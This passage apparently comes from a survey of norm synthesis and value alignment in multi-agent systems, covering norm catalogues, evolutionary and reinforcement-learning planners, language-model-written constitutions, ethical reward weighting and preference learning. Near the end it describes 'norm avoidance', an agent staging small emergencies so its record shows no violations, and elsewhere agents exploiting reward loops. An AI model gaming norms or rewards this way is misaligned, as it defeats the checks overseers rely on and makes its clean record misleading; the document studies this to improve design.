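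In the 2020 paper, Serramia and colleagues also criticise the scores. It is hard to say whether a norm promotes honesty to degree 0.5 or 0.7, and adding up the scores can favour a value just because many norms support it. Three norms that each fully promote a value with weight 1 outscore a single norm that fully promotes a value with weight 2. They therefore ask the decision maker only which values each norm promotes and how the values rank. From this they rank the norms, and then the sets of norms. Suppose norm 1 promotes the top value, norms 2 and 3 promote a lesser one, and norms 1 and 2 are mutually exclusive. Every set with norm 1 ranks above every set without it, and among the sets with norm 1, larger ones rank higher, so the best sound set consists of norms 1 and 3.

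This fixes the bias but gives the top value absolute priority, so a hundred norms that promote the second value cannot outweigh one that promotes the first. The ranking also ignores how strongly a norm promotes a value. In the phone marketplace, norms A and B would rank equally because both promote honesty.

In 2023, the same group went back to numbers, but derived them from judgements about actions instead of assuming them. For each value, somebody judges how praiseworthy it is to perform an action (α⁺) and to skip it (α⁻), both on a scale from -1 to 1. An action cannot be praiseworthy both to perform and to skip. The scores follow from the type of norm:

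- An obligation to perform the action scores (α⁺ − α⁻)/2.
- A prohibition scores the negative of this.
- A permission scores the same as the obligation, multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1 that the designer picks.

If listing defects rates 0.8 for honesty and not listing them rates −1, an obligation to list them scores (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, as in the table. A prohibition on listing them would score −0.9. The formula makes the scores consistent with each other, but people still have to supply the ratings.

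The group tried this with data from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They used the method to recommend whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and divorce, based on two values, religion and permissiveness. Religious respondents' answers determined how each action was judged under religion, and the other respondents' answers determined how it was judged under permissiveness. The size of each group determined the weight of its value. The method recommended permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

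But averaging the groups' answers, weighted by group size, gives the average answer of the whole population. In this application, then, using values and norms amounts to taking an opinion poll, and it doesn't protect a minority that most people want to restrict. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian and has the usual risks of utilitarianism. A designer could add a value such as equal treatment, but would have to decide how much weight to give it.

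Catalogue selection also assumes that, apart from the relations in the catalogue, a norm contributes the same amount whichever other norms are in force. In the tax society, fines did nothing without detection, and a sum of separate scores would not reflect this dependence. Montes and Sierra's simulation captures such effects because it scores outcomes. A catalogue is much easier to evaluate because it needs no model of the agents, but for the same reason its scores measure what the norms prescribe rather than what happens when agents live under them.

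### Searching for several values at once

By contrast, Riad and colleagues simulate the agents when they search for a Pareto front. They run four existing evolutionary algorithms 30 times each and compare them mainly by hypervolume, which is larger when the candidates on the front score better and cover more of the possible trade-offs.

| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | Hypervolume, five values |
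|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| SPEA2 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

NSGA-II has the best average when equality and fairness are the only values, although SPEA2 and MOEA/DD are statistically tied with it. With five values, NSGA-II comes last, and MOMBI2, which was useless with two, is statistically tied for first. A designer who adds values should therefore not assume that the same algorithm will still work well.

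In the five-value test, Riad and colleagues give the second-poorest group no value of its own to see how other people's values affect it. The winning norms score 0.76 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. The richest group ends up with 24% of the total wealth, not much more than the 20% it would have under perfect equality.

The fourth group wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, and its score of 1.05, taken literally, means it gained more than the whole fund. The shares of the fund in this solution add up to 372%. If the program had scaled them down to 100%, the largest share would have been 27%, and no group of 40 agents could have gained close to the whole fund. The program therefore seems to have paid out more money than the fund contained. This makes the scores hard to trust as evidence that one set of norms can satisfy all these groups, though the comparison of algorithms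 may still be informative, since all four algorithms were run on the same problem.

### Planners that learn

Reinforcement learning can also produce rules. A planner sets them, observes how the agents respond, and receives a reward for good results. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, a Salesforce project from 2020 that trained a tax planner while simulated workers learned to respond to its taxes. In DeepMind's Democratic AI, from 2022, a planner learned to divide the proceeds of an investment game, and most human players voted for its scheme over the alternatives.

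In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) train a planner for a population connected in a network. Each player shares a pool of resources with its neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's pool. Cooperators contribute to all their pools, defectors contribute nothing, and each pool grows before the planner divides it among its members. A player can cooperate only if it has at least one unit for each of its pools, so a player with three neighbours needs four units. A player with fewer units than it needs is stuck in what Oin and colleagues call a poverty trap.

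After 200 steps under the learned planner, nearly everybody cooperates and the Gini index is about 0.3. Two obvious rules do worse. Equal shares give defectors as much as cooperators, and cooperation falls to almost zero. Shares in proportion to contributions keep about half the players cooperating but leave a Gini index of about 0.65, since players who have more can contribute more and get more back. These figures come from networks in which a few players have very many connections.

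People can't read a trained neural network as a norm, so Oin and colleagues studied what the planner does and turned it into simpler rules. One rule mixes equal and proportional shares according to how many connections a player has. Players with few connections need protection from the poverty trap, those in the middle need a reward for contributing, and the pools around the best-connected players need redistribution. This rule performs almost as well as the planner and holds up better when the players' network or the parameters change. The planner was therefore most useful for discovering a rule. However, the players switch strategies by a fixed formula, and people or language models might respond differently.

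### Rules written by language models

A language model can act as a planner without being trained for it. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets income tax rates for simulated workers and adjusts them based on the results. The benchmark is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives the best tax rates from how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. The language model's schedule raised social welfare by 93% over the US baseline, compared with 114% for a Saez schedule tuned by trying out variations. The Saez schedule had an advantage, because in at least one setting its tuning started from the language model's solution. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model produced the best social outcome of the four tax systems tested, including Saez. The two results come from different simulations, so they do not settle which method is better, but the language model's tax rates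 were at least competitive in both.

Language models can write the norm itself, rather than only setting numbers, such as tax rates, in a form that somebody else designed. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt for turning a management goal into one norm, with a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a way to enforce it and a way to appeal. The prompt lists the roles, actions and kinds of evidence that exist in the simulated society, which should stop the model from writing a norm that nobody could check. A norm that reads well can still have bad effects, and a designer has to run it to find out.

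*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) evolves constitutions, searching for ones under which a society of language models stays stable and makes collective progress. A constitution here is a set of plain-language rules, each with a name, some guidance and a priority. When several rules apply, the agents follow the one with the highest priority. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares this kind of evolution with deliberation, in which the agents amend the rules themselves. Each agent sees the current constitution and a summary of how the society has performed, including which agents dropped out. It can then propose to add, change or repeal a rule, and must justify the proposal.

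These constitutions are instructions for interpreting observations and choosing actions, so they work only if agents read and follow them. An operator can arrange this for agents whose instructions it controls. Amazon, for example, could publish a constitution for shopping assistants, but it could not put one into the prompt of an assistant it doesn't control, such as Muse.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), one language model writes a program that controls all the agents in a game, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, improves the first one's prompt, feedback and tools. In the game Cleanup, ten agents collect apples that grow only while the river is clean. Cleaning helps the group but sets back the agent that does it. With the hand-designed set-up, the average total reward per step was 1.93 when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the program and 0.86 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. After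 the redesign, both reached about 3.1 to 3.2.

The rules depended heavily on the goal. Opus added an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a cleaning rota, in every run where it had to maximise the reward of the worst-off agent, and in none where it had to maximise the total. With Gemini, the rota raised the worst-off agent's reward over a game from below −80 to 290, while the total was only 1% lower than in the runs that maximised it. In this game, at least, fairness barely reduced the total, because a fair rota also ensures that enough agents clean.

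Gallego points out that this does not solve the social dilemma in the usual sense. A single program runs all ten agents, so none of them can skip its turn. If each agent had a different owner, it could break the rota like any other norm, and an agent that cared only about its own apples would do better by leaving the cleaning to the other nine.

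## Training individual agents to hold values

The main attraction of training agents to hold values is that they can act on those values even where no rule applies and no one is monitoring them. A norm covers only the situations its author foresaw, and sanctions deter only agents that expect they might be caught. Suppose a marketplace requires sellers to list scratches and cracks, and a seller's agent learns that a phone overheats while charging, which the buyer won't notice until long after the sale. No rule requires the agent to disclose this, but if it gives weight to honesty, it has a reason to tell the buyer even if the platform would never find out.

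Even detailed rules leave agents many choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2026) considers software agents that negotiate agreements on behalf of people. In the research it builds on, norms determine which agreements are valid, and the agents negotiate to choose one of them. For example, if a platform allows any price and any delivery date within two weeks, the agents' priorities determine how much extra a buyer in a hurry has to pay. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want agents that represent human values explicitly and can reason about them. Since people weigh values differently, the agents acting for them should too.

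The most common way to train an agent to hold a value is to reward behaviour that reflects it. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many researchers add an ethical reward to the ordinary reward for profit or efficiency. Others only penalise unethical behaviour. Either way, somebody has to decide how much weight to give ethics relative to profit or efficiency.

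### How large an ethical reward has to be

Suppose a seller's agent can sell a cracked phone for 300 if it hides the crack and 270 if it discloses the crack. The designer gives an ethical reward of −10 for hiding a crack and 0 for disclosing it, and multiplies this reward by a weight *w* before adding it to the price. The agent's total reward is then 300 − 10*w* for hiding the crack and 270 for disclosing it. These are equal when *w* is 3, so any larger weight, such as 3.01, makes disclosing the better choice.

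Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, generalise this calculation to agents that act over many steps. They call it ethical embedding. The agent has an individual reward *R*₀ for its own goal, a reward *R*_N that is negative when it violates a norm, and a reward *R*_E that is positive when it does something praiseworthy. The designer trains it on the sum

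*R* = *R*₀ + *w*(*R*_N + *R*_E)

An ethical policy minimizes penalties and maximizes praise. Among these policies, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the agent to learn one with the highest individual reward. They must find a weight at which every optimal policy is of this kind.

They prove that such a weight exists if the environment is finite and has at least one ethical policy. A finite environment has a finite number of policies that pick a definite action in every state. Each unethical policy may earn more individual reward than the ethical one, but it falls short in ethical reward, so a large enough weight makes it worse overall. The weight therefore has to satisfy

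*w* > (individual reward gained by the unethical policy) / (ethical reward lost by it)

for every unethical policy. For the phone, this is 30/10 = 3. The algorithm saves time by comparing only policies that are optimal for some weight.

Their example is a small game in which a piece of garbage blocks an agent's way. The agent can throw the garbage at another agent, which is fastest, push it into a bin, which is slowest, or move it aside without hitting anybody. The agent receives a reward of 20 for being at its destination and −1 for every step elsewhere. It also receives −10 for hitting the other agent and 10 for using the bin. The table gives the expected discounted rewards from the start of the game, followed by the totals for three weights.

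| What the agent does | Individual | Penalty | Praise | Total, *w* = 0.1 | Total, *w* = 0.5 | Total, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 3.67 | −0.33 | −5.33 |
| Moves it aside | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 2.99 |

Using the bin beats throwing the garbage once the weight exceeds 4.08/12.4 = 0.33, but it beats moving the garbage aside only when the weight exceeds 1.68/2.4 = 0.7. A designer who compared only the best and worst behaviour would choose too small a weight and get an agent that avoids harm but never uses the bin. With a weight of 0.71, the agent that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained learned to use the bin.

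The formula also shows how an ethical reward can be too small to outweigh temptation. If hiding the crack in a more expensive phone gains 80, the weight has to exceed 8, and an agent trained with a weight of 3.01 will be honest about cheap phones and lie about expensive ones. The designer therefore has to know the largest temptation the agent will face. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the algorithm to a simulated moral dilemma about rescuing a person. The necessary weight was 0.53 when the agent always started from the same state, but 3.56 when it had to behave ethically from every state. An agent trained with the smaller weight could therefore behave well in ordinary runs but badly if something unusual happened.

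The designer could in theory avoid this problem by giving the ethical reward a very large weight, but that can make the individual reward too small by comparison for the agent to ever learn its job.

The theorem also assumes that an ethical policy exists, meaning one that breaks no norms and earns the most praise possible. If an agent can save a drowning person only by trespassing, no policy does both, so the theorem does not apply. This is a serious restriction because such conflicts are common in ordinary life.

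### Ethical rewards for several agents

With several agents, the right weight for one agent could depend on what the others do. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) therefore looks for a weight that makes ethical behaviour dominant, meaning each agent does best by behaving ethically whatever the others do. An agent can then learn its policy without predicting the others' policies.

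Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists if each agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do, and that also earns the most individual reward among the ethical policies. Many situations do not meet this condition. When two robots approach each other in a corridor, keeping left is considerate only if the other robot keeps left too, so neither left nor right is best in every case. They have no general test for whether an environment meets the condition, and list finding one as future work.

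To calculate the weight, they first work out each agent's ethical policy. Then, for each agent in turn, they hold the others to their ethical policies and compute the weight that agent needs. They use the largest of these weights for every agent. This shortcut works only if each agent is most tempted to act unethically when the others already act ethically. That makes sense for a rescue that needs just one rescuer, where each agent would most like to stay out of the water when another is already in it.

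In their test game, two agents gather apples on a grid of twelve squares. Each needs ten apples to survive, and when both reach an apple at the same time, the more efficient agent always gets it. Agents can also donate apples to a box or take apples from it. An agent gets −1 for each step on which it has fewer than ten apples, 1 for gathering an apple and −1 for donating one. The ethical rewards are 0.7 for donating a surplus apple when the box has room, and −1 for taking from the box when the agent already has ten or more apples.

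An agent with surplus apples, a half-full box and no apples nearby gets 0.7*w* − 1 from donating and 0 from doing nothing, so it donates if *w* exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Taking an apple from the box brings −*w*, always worse than doing nothing. None of these numbers depends on the other agent's action, so above that threshold donating is dominant in this state. The weights needed over the whole game are higher, presumably because an agent that stops to donate loses time it could spend gathering. With a box for five apples, the less efficient agent needs a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one needs 1.6, so both get 2.6.

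Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the agents separately for each box size, and once without ethical rewards. They then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each training run.

| Training | Apples, less efficient agent | Apples, more efficient agent | Apples left in the box | Runs in which both survive | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical rewards | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
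| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The ethical rewards clearly helped the weaker agent, which otherwise died in most runs, but the largest box did not help it more than the smallest. Both agents finished with fewer apples, and more than a third of all apples sat unused in the box. The Gini index fell mainly because the richer agent gave away apples that nobody took. Agents receive the reward for donating whether or not anybody needs the apple, so they learned to donate regardless of need. Like the fairness score in the tax society, the reward is an imperfect proxy for a value.

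Applying the theorem to this game also presents a problem. Once the box is full, an agent with plenty of apples can earn more praise only by taking an apple out and putting it back. No policy can therefore both earn the most praise and avoid every penalty, so strictly speaking the game has no ethical policy. The agents behaved well anyway, because each such loop loses 1 in reward and gains only 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues claim that any other positive reward for donating, such as 2.34, would have led to the same behaviour. This appears to be wrong, because at 2.34 the loop would gain more than it loses, even with later rewards discounted, and an agent trained with a weight of 2.6 would benefit from moving the same apple in and out of the box forever.

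Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, scale the method up to five agents on a 16-by-32 map, where each agent sees only the area around it. They use neural networks, which can handle far more states but might not find the optimal policy. They first train the agents with a very large weight to set a standard of ethical behaviour. They then restart from a weight of zero and increase it until newly trained agents meet that standard. The agents learned to behave ethically in their experiments, but the method no longer guarantees that they will.

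Their figures for one agent show that weighting ethical rewards too heavily can make an agent much worse at looking after itself without making it more ethical. Without ethical rewards, the agent collected −171 in individual reward and 0.5 in ethical reward. These became −180 and 20.7 at a weight of 1.6, and −250 and 20.1 at the very large weight.

### Who can supply the rewards

Training normally requires access to the agent. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues try to get around this by presenting their method as a way to design environments. They assume that the agents choose their own learning algorithms and that nobody can change the agents' preferences. For comparison, they gave the agents the individual and ethical rewards separately, with a learning algorithm that prioritizes one over the other. When the algorithm put ethics first, both agents survived. When it put the agents' own goals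 first, the agents didn't use the donation box and the weaker one died. Agents that choose their own algorithms could prioritize either reward, so the designer removes this choice by combining the two rewards into one number.

But that number has to affect what the agents pursue. In a simulation, the designer sets the agents' reward, so adding 0.7 to it is enough. Amazon cannot add anything to the reward that Meta uses to train Muse. It could pay Muse's users for good conduct or charge them for bad conduct, but those subsidies and fines would be norms. Amazon would use the ethical weight to decide how large to make them.

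The difference matters most when agents are unmonitored. An agent that has finished training on ethical rewards keeps its policy even if the rewards stop. An agent that responds to fines may stop behaving well when they are not enforced, and so may one that keeps learning after the ethical rewards stop. Training can therefore produce honest behaviour without surveillance, but only someone who controls the training can use it this way.

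It is less clear that ethical rewards help where nobody wrote a rule. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the ethical reward function contains all the ethical knowledge the environment requires, so somebody has to decide in advance which actions deserve praise or punishment in which states. If the designer of the marketplace did not think of overheating phones when writing the rules, the designer of the reward may not have thought of them either. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* suggests that researchers should now accept that reinforcement learning can balance several objectives, and concentrate on how to represent ethics in those objectives. One way is to learn the representation from people.

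### Learning values from people

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) is an early attempt to train an agent to hold values. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, to learn one reward function for each expert who demonstrates a task. It then learns how much weight to give each reward by repeatedly showing a person two of the agent's attempts and asking which is better. The agent continues to train as the answers come in.

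After each answer, the program updates the probability of each possible set of weights, using a model in which people usually choose the attempt with the higher weighted reward but sometimes make mistakes. If the two totals differ by *d*, the probability of choosing the attempt with the higher total is 1/(1 + e^−*d*). Suppose one attempt scores 3 for rescuing people and 0 for fighting a fire, while another scores 0 and 3. Suppose also that there are only two possible sets of weights, 0.8 for rescue and 0.2 for firefighting, or the reverse. The totals differ by 1.8, so somebody with the first set would choose the rescue with a probability of 86%, and somebody with the second set with a probability of 14%. If the two sets were equally likely beforehand, one vote for the rescue raises the probability of the first from 50% to 86%.

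Peschl and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The agent's built-in reward covered only time at the extinguisher. After ten questions, it consistently rescued everyone but spent less time on the fire than it could have. After 25, its behaviour closely matched the preferences. The demonstrations came from another trained agent, and the answers came from a simple rule: prefer the attempt that saves more people, and break ties by time at the extinguisher. Real people would be less consistent. The method also learned one reward per expert without identifying the values behind it. If a nurse and a firefighter acted differently, the rewards would not show whether they disagreed about what safety means or about how much it matters.

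Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues distinguish a value's grounding, which is its meaning in a particular setting, from a value system, which weighs values against each other. A grounding ranks courses of action by how well they promote the value. Like a value semantics function, it turns an abstract value into numbers, but it scores what an agent does along the way as well as the state in which the system ends up.

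For example, two drivers can each take a motorway or a back road to work. The motorway scores 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on safety, and the back road scores 0.4 on speed and 0.8 on safety. These invented scores are the grounding. A driver who weights speed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 rates the motorway at 0.69 and the back road at 0.52. A driver with the opposite weights rates them at 0.41 and 0.68. The drivers choose different routes even though they agree about which is faster and which is safer.

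An observer who sees only the choices learns little about the weights. Any driver whose weight on speed is above 0.55 takes the motorway, so one trip does not distinguish a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.9. If the motorway were both faster and safer, every driver would take it and the observer would learn nothing about their weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test such a case with routes on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads, where correlations between the values make the drivers' value systems hard to recover. Their other test is a simulation of firefighters, where the difficulty is learning what the values mean.

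Another weakness of demonstrations is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Demonstrations also show mostly what people consider best. A program that has only seen honest sellers may learn that honesty is best without learning whether hiding a scratch is worse than hiding a faulty battery. Comparisons can also cover bad options, which an agent will need to rank when it faces an unforeseen situation where every option is flawed.

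*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from individuals to groups. Each person compares two behaviours and says which one better promotes a given value and which one they prefer overall. From the answers, the program learns one grounding for the whole society. It also sorts people into clusters with similar priorities and trains a policy for each cluster.

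The program has to decide how many clusters to use. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of behaviours. If a cluster's value system mispredicts ten of a member's overall preferences, the error for that member is 0.1. Representativeness is 1 minus the average error over all members of the society. Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree. If there are two clusters and they disagree on 30 pairs, conciseness is 0.3. Adding a third cluster that differs from the first on only two pairs might improve representativeness slightly, but conciseness would drop to 0.02, which suggests the third cluster isn't worth adding.

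When Serramia and colleagues combined survey answers in proportion to group size, a minority's views had little influence on the recommended norm. Clusters avoid this problem with averaging because a minority can keep its own value system and policy. That works well for personal assistants, since a buyer who cares about the environment and a buyer who wants the lowest price can use different ones. But clusters don't settle how to make a decision that applies to everybody, such as whether a marketplace should ban a product.

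The method also relies on people agreeing on what the values mean. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider near-consensus realistic in many fields, such as medicine. People might find it harder to agree on fairness in a marketplace, since some may take it to mean equal prices and others full disclosure. If two equal halves of a society give opposite answers about fairness on 40 of 100 pairs, any common answer on those pairs will be wrong for half the people, and the average agreement with the common grounding cannot exceed 80%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure this agreement, which they call coherence, so a designer could at least notice the problem. The simulated tests cannot show how often such disagreement would arise among real people.

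Adding up weighted scores also rules out some reasonable preferences. For example, three options might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two values. If the weights sum to 1, at least one of the first two options always gets a total of 0.5 or more, while the third gets 0.45. The model therefore cannot represent a person who prefers the balanced option. Multiplying the scores, as Montes and Sierra did for equality and fairness, would favour that option, but most reinforcement learning algorithms are much easier to use with sums.

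### Fine-tuning language models

A language model already has some grasp of what words like "honest" mean, so it might apply a value to situations not described in its training. The simplest approach would be to tell it how to behave. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tests language models in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, set in stories that make one choice morally preferable. The experiments vary the story, the opponent's behaviour and whether the agent risks going out of business or otherwise failing to survive. Even with an explicit moral context, the models often failed to do the right thing, particularly when it lowered their payoff, so understanding a value is not enough to make a model act on it.

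Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected data, is meant to close this gap. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues explored using it to make language models behave more cooperatively and morally. In a game, the designer can write a moral theory as a reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma given earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), a utilitarian reward could be the sum of both players' payoffs. This makes the agent cooperate whatever the other does, like the prosocial agent described earlier.

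A duty-based reward might instead be the agent's own payoff minus a penalty for defecting against a cooperator. With a penalty of 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, the penalty doesn't apply, so the agent still earns more by defecting. Both rewards prevent the agent from exploiting a cooperative partner, but only the utilitarian agent lets a selfish partner exploit it.

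*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains the model on examples instead of rewards. It starts from two characters in economics. *Homo economicus* maximises its own payoff, while *homo moralis* also considers what would happen if everybody acted as it does. With a moral weight κ between 0 and 1, *homo moralis* values a choice at

(1 − κ) × (its actual payoff) + κ × (its payoff if the other player made the same choice)

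In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, *homo moralis* values cooperating with a cooperator at 2 and defecting at 3(1 − κ) + κ = 3 − 2κ. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 2κ and defecting at 1. In both cases it cooperates if κ exceeds 0.5 and defects if κ is lower, just as an agent defects when its ethical weight is too small.

The experimenters used a version of the game in which one player moves first. They calculated what each character would do, wrote the answers as chat conversations, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them through OpenAI's public service. Both characters had the same beliefs about how other people play, so the training examples differed only because the characters wanted different things. The experimenters wanted to find out whether a small set of examples derived from theory could make the models behave differently from each other.

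This is a cheap way to train an agent, and a firm can fine-tune a model it rents if the provider allows it.

The training examples came from a single game and contain nothing about phones or disclosure, so a fine-tuned model will be honest about an overheating phone only if it has learned something more general than how to play that game. A model that cooperates in every test may have learned to consider other people, or it may have learned to pick the option with a particular label. An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by renaming the options, changing the payoffs or switching to another game. Each test rules out some explanations, but the trained model does not contain κ as a number that an inspector could read.

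Other learned policies are hard to inspect too. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* points out that trial-and-error methods handle complicated environments well but cannot guarantee what the system has learned, including whether it will break a norm deliberately. With explicit value systems like those of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, an inspector can read the weights that a designer trained the agent on and check whether they are reasonable, but not whether the agent learned to act on them in every situation.

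In the thesis, a reinforcement learning agent does the task while a separate program uses explicit reasoning to judge its behaviour. The program collects arguments for and against applying each norm in the current situation, on behalf of parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the law. People can then read why the program counted an action as a violation, even if they can't read the agent's policy.

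A trained agent can still look for loopholes in norms, much as other trained agents exploit mistakes in their rewards. The thesis describes this as norm avoidance. One way an agent can do this is to create a situation in which the norm no longer applies. In the earlier example, alice owed a fine for missing a deadline unless there was an emergency. An agent trained to avoid fines might discover that causing a small emergency is easier than meeting the deadline. Its record would show no violations, so a designer would have to examine how the emergencies started to find out what the agent had learned.

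## Adjusting norms and agents' values together

Suppose the operator in the earlier example finds that alice stages small emergencies to escape her fines. The operator could rewrite the norm so that an emergency excuses her only if she didn't cause it, or retrain her to give weight to the deadline itself. Norm synthesis offers only the first fix, and learning-based alignment only the second. A third position is that designers should adjust the norms and the agents together, instead of holding one fixed while designing the other.

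Researchers have mostly studied norm synthesis and value learning separately. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) suggests that value alignment researchers may overlook the large body of work on constructing norms, perhaps because that work doesn't use the term "value alignment" or doesn't involve neural networks.

### Value-norm equilibrium

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers systems where every software agent acts for a person or organisation that is accountable for its actions. It treats values as intrinsic motives and norms as extrinsic ones. A seller's agent might disclose a cracked screen because its owner values honesty, or because the platform requires it. The system is in value-norm equilibrium when values and norms agree, so that an agent can obey the norms while acting on its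 owner's values. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the definition doesn't mention payoffs. Ajmeri and colleagues think that getting close to this equilibrium is good enough, and that some disobedience may even be healthy.

Their examples of misalignment come from a pandemic. Compulsory vaccination may conflict with a person's values, most passengers may ignore a strict mask rule, and a vaccination requirement may outlast the pandemic. In the last case, the requirement is out of date, and nobody's values need to change.

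Counting violations would not be enough to detect such problems, because when nearly everybody complies, they may believe in the norm or merely fear the fine. A single violation may be noise, but repeated violations, open challenges to a norm or falling trust in the institution would be evidence of misalignment. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest that agents could deliberately break a norm when little is at stake and explain why, and that systems could monitor how people feel about enforcement. They want to combine these signals into indices of misalignment for individuals, groups and the whole system.

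The organisation can respond by revising its norms, and each person or agent by reconsidering its values. Reconsidering values may change their order or strength, or reveal a priority that nobody had made explicit. Ajmeri and colleagues want both responses because either alone could go wrong. An organisation that only revised its norms might keep changing them to meet every passing demand of its members. If the members never reconsidered their values, the organisation might have to keep adding more rigid and complicated rules.

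This is a research agenda, and nobody has built the system it describes. One obstacle is that designers usually write norms as formal rules but have to infer values from behaviour, and no common framework exists for comparing the two.

### Agents that judge norms

Montes and colleagues would let the agents revise the norms themselves. The designer gives each agent goals that express human values, a way to predict a norm's effects, and a procedure for reaching agreement with the other agents, but does not write the norms. An agent can satisfy a goal to any degree and is content once it reaches that goal's threshold, which is higher for more important values.

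In the tax society, the agents' thresholds determine whether one tax rate can satisfy them all. A flat tax with an equal payout lowers the Gini index in proportion to the rate, so a 25% tax lowers it from 0.33 to 0.25. If one agent measures equality as 1 minus the Gini index and has a threshold of 0.75, it needs a tax of at least 25%. Another agent wants people to keep at least 70% of what they own, so it accepts at most 30%. Any rate from 25% to 30% satisfies both, whereas an agent that wanted as much equality as possible would demand 100%. If the first agent's threshold were 0.8, it would need a tax of at least 40%, and no rate would satisfy both.

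The agents would then have to vote, argue or negotiate, and Montes and colleagues accept that the result may conflict with some agents' values. If agents vote in an open marketplace, a firm could also register a thousand copies of its agent and outvote everybody else.

In the 2023 proposal by Montes and colleagues, agents would predict a norm's effects by formal analysis or simulation, much as Montes and Sierra's search does from outside the system. The agents would take each other's values into account only through the norms that the group adopts. Montes and colleagues leave theory of mind, or direct reasoning about what other agents think and do, to another paper. Their proposal is a blue-sky paper without an implementation.

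### Learning the norms already in force

An agent can't obey or judge a norm it doesn't know about, and groups often leave their norms unwritten. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that infer norms by watching others. The agents assume that everybody follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. The learning algorithm has four steps:

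1. The learner starts with a list of possible norms and assigns each a low probability.
2. When another agent acts, the learner calculates how likely that action would be if a given norm were in force. It does so by planning from the other agent's position, with a cost for violations. An action with expected value *Q* gets a probability proportional to e^*Q*.
3. It updates the probability of each norm separately with Bayes' rule, so actions that a norm would explain well make that norm more probable.
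4. It obeys every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold. Normally it collects rewards without breaking any prohibitions, but when an obligation comes into force it switches to fulfilling that.

For example, suppose an agent finds an apple on somebody else's land, and taking it is worth 2 to the agent while walking on is worth 0. Without a norm, the agent would walk on with a probability of 12%. If a norm against taking other agents' apples lowered the value of taking it by 4, to −2, the agent would walk on with a probability of 88%. A learner that starts with a 5% belief in the norm moves to 28% after seeing an agent walk on once, 74% after seeing it twice and just over 95% after seeing it three times. If the learner then sees an agent take the apple, its belief falls back to 74%.

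Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the algorithm in a simulated orchard beside a river that gets polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. A fourth agent had 300 steps to find these norms among 68 candidates. Averaged over 13 runs, it found 83% of the five norms, but only 32% of the norms it came to believe in were real, or roughly four real norms and nine imaginary ones. When only one norm was in force, it still acquired about nine imaginary ones.

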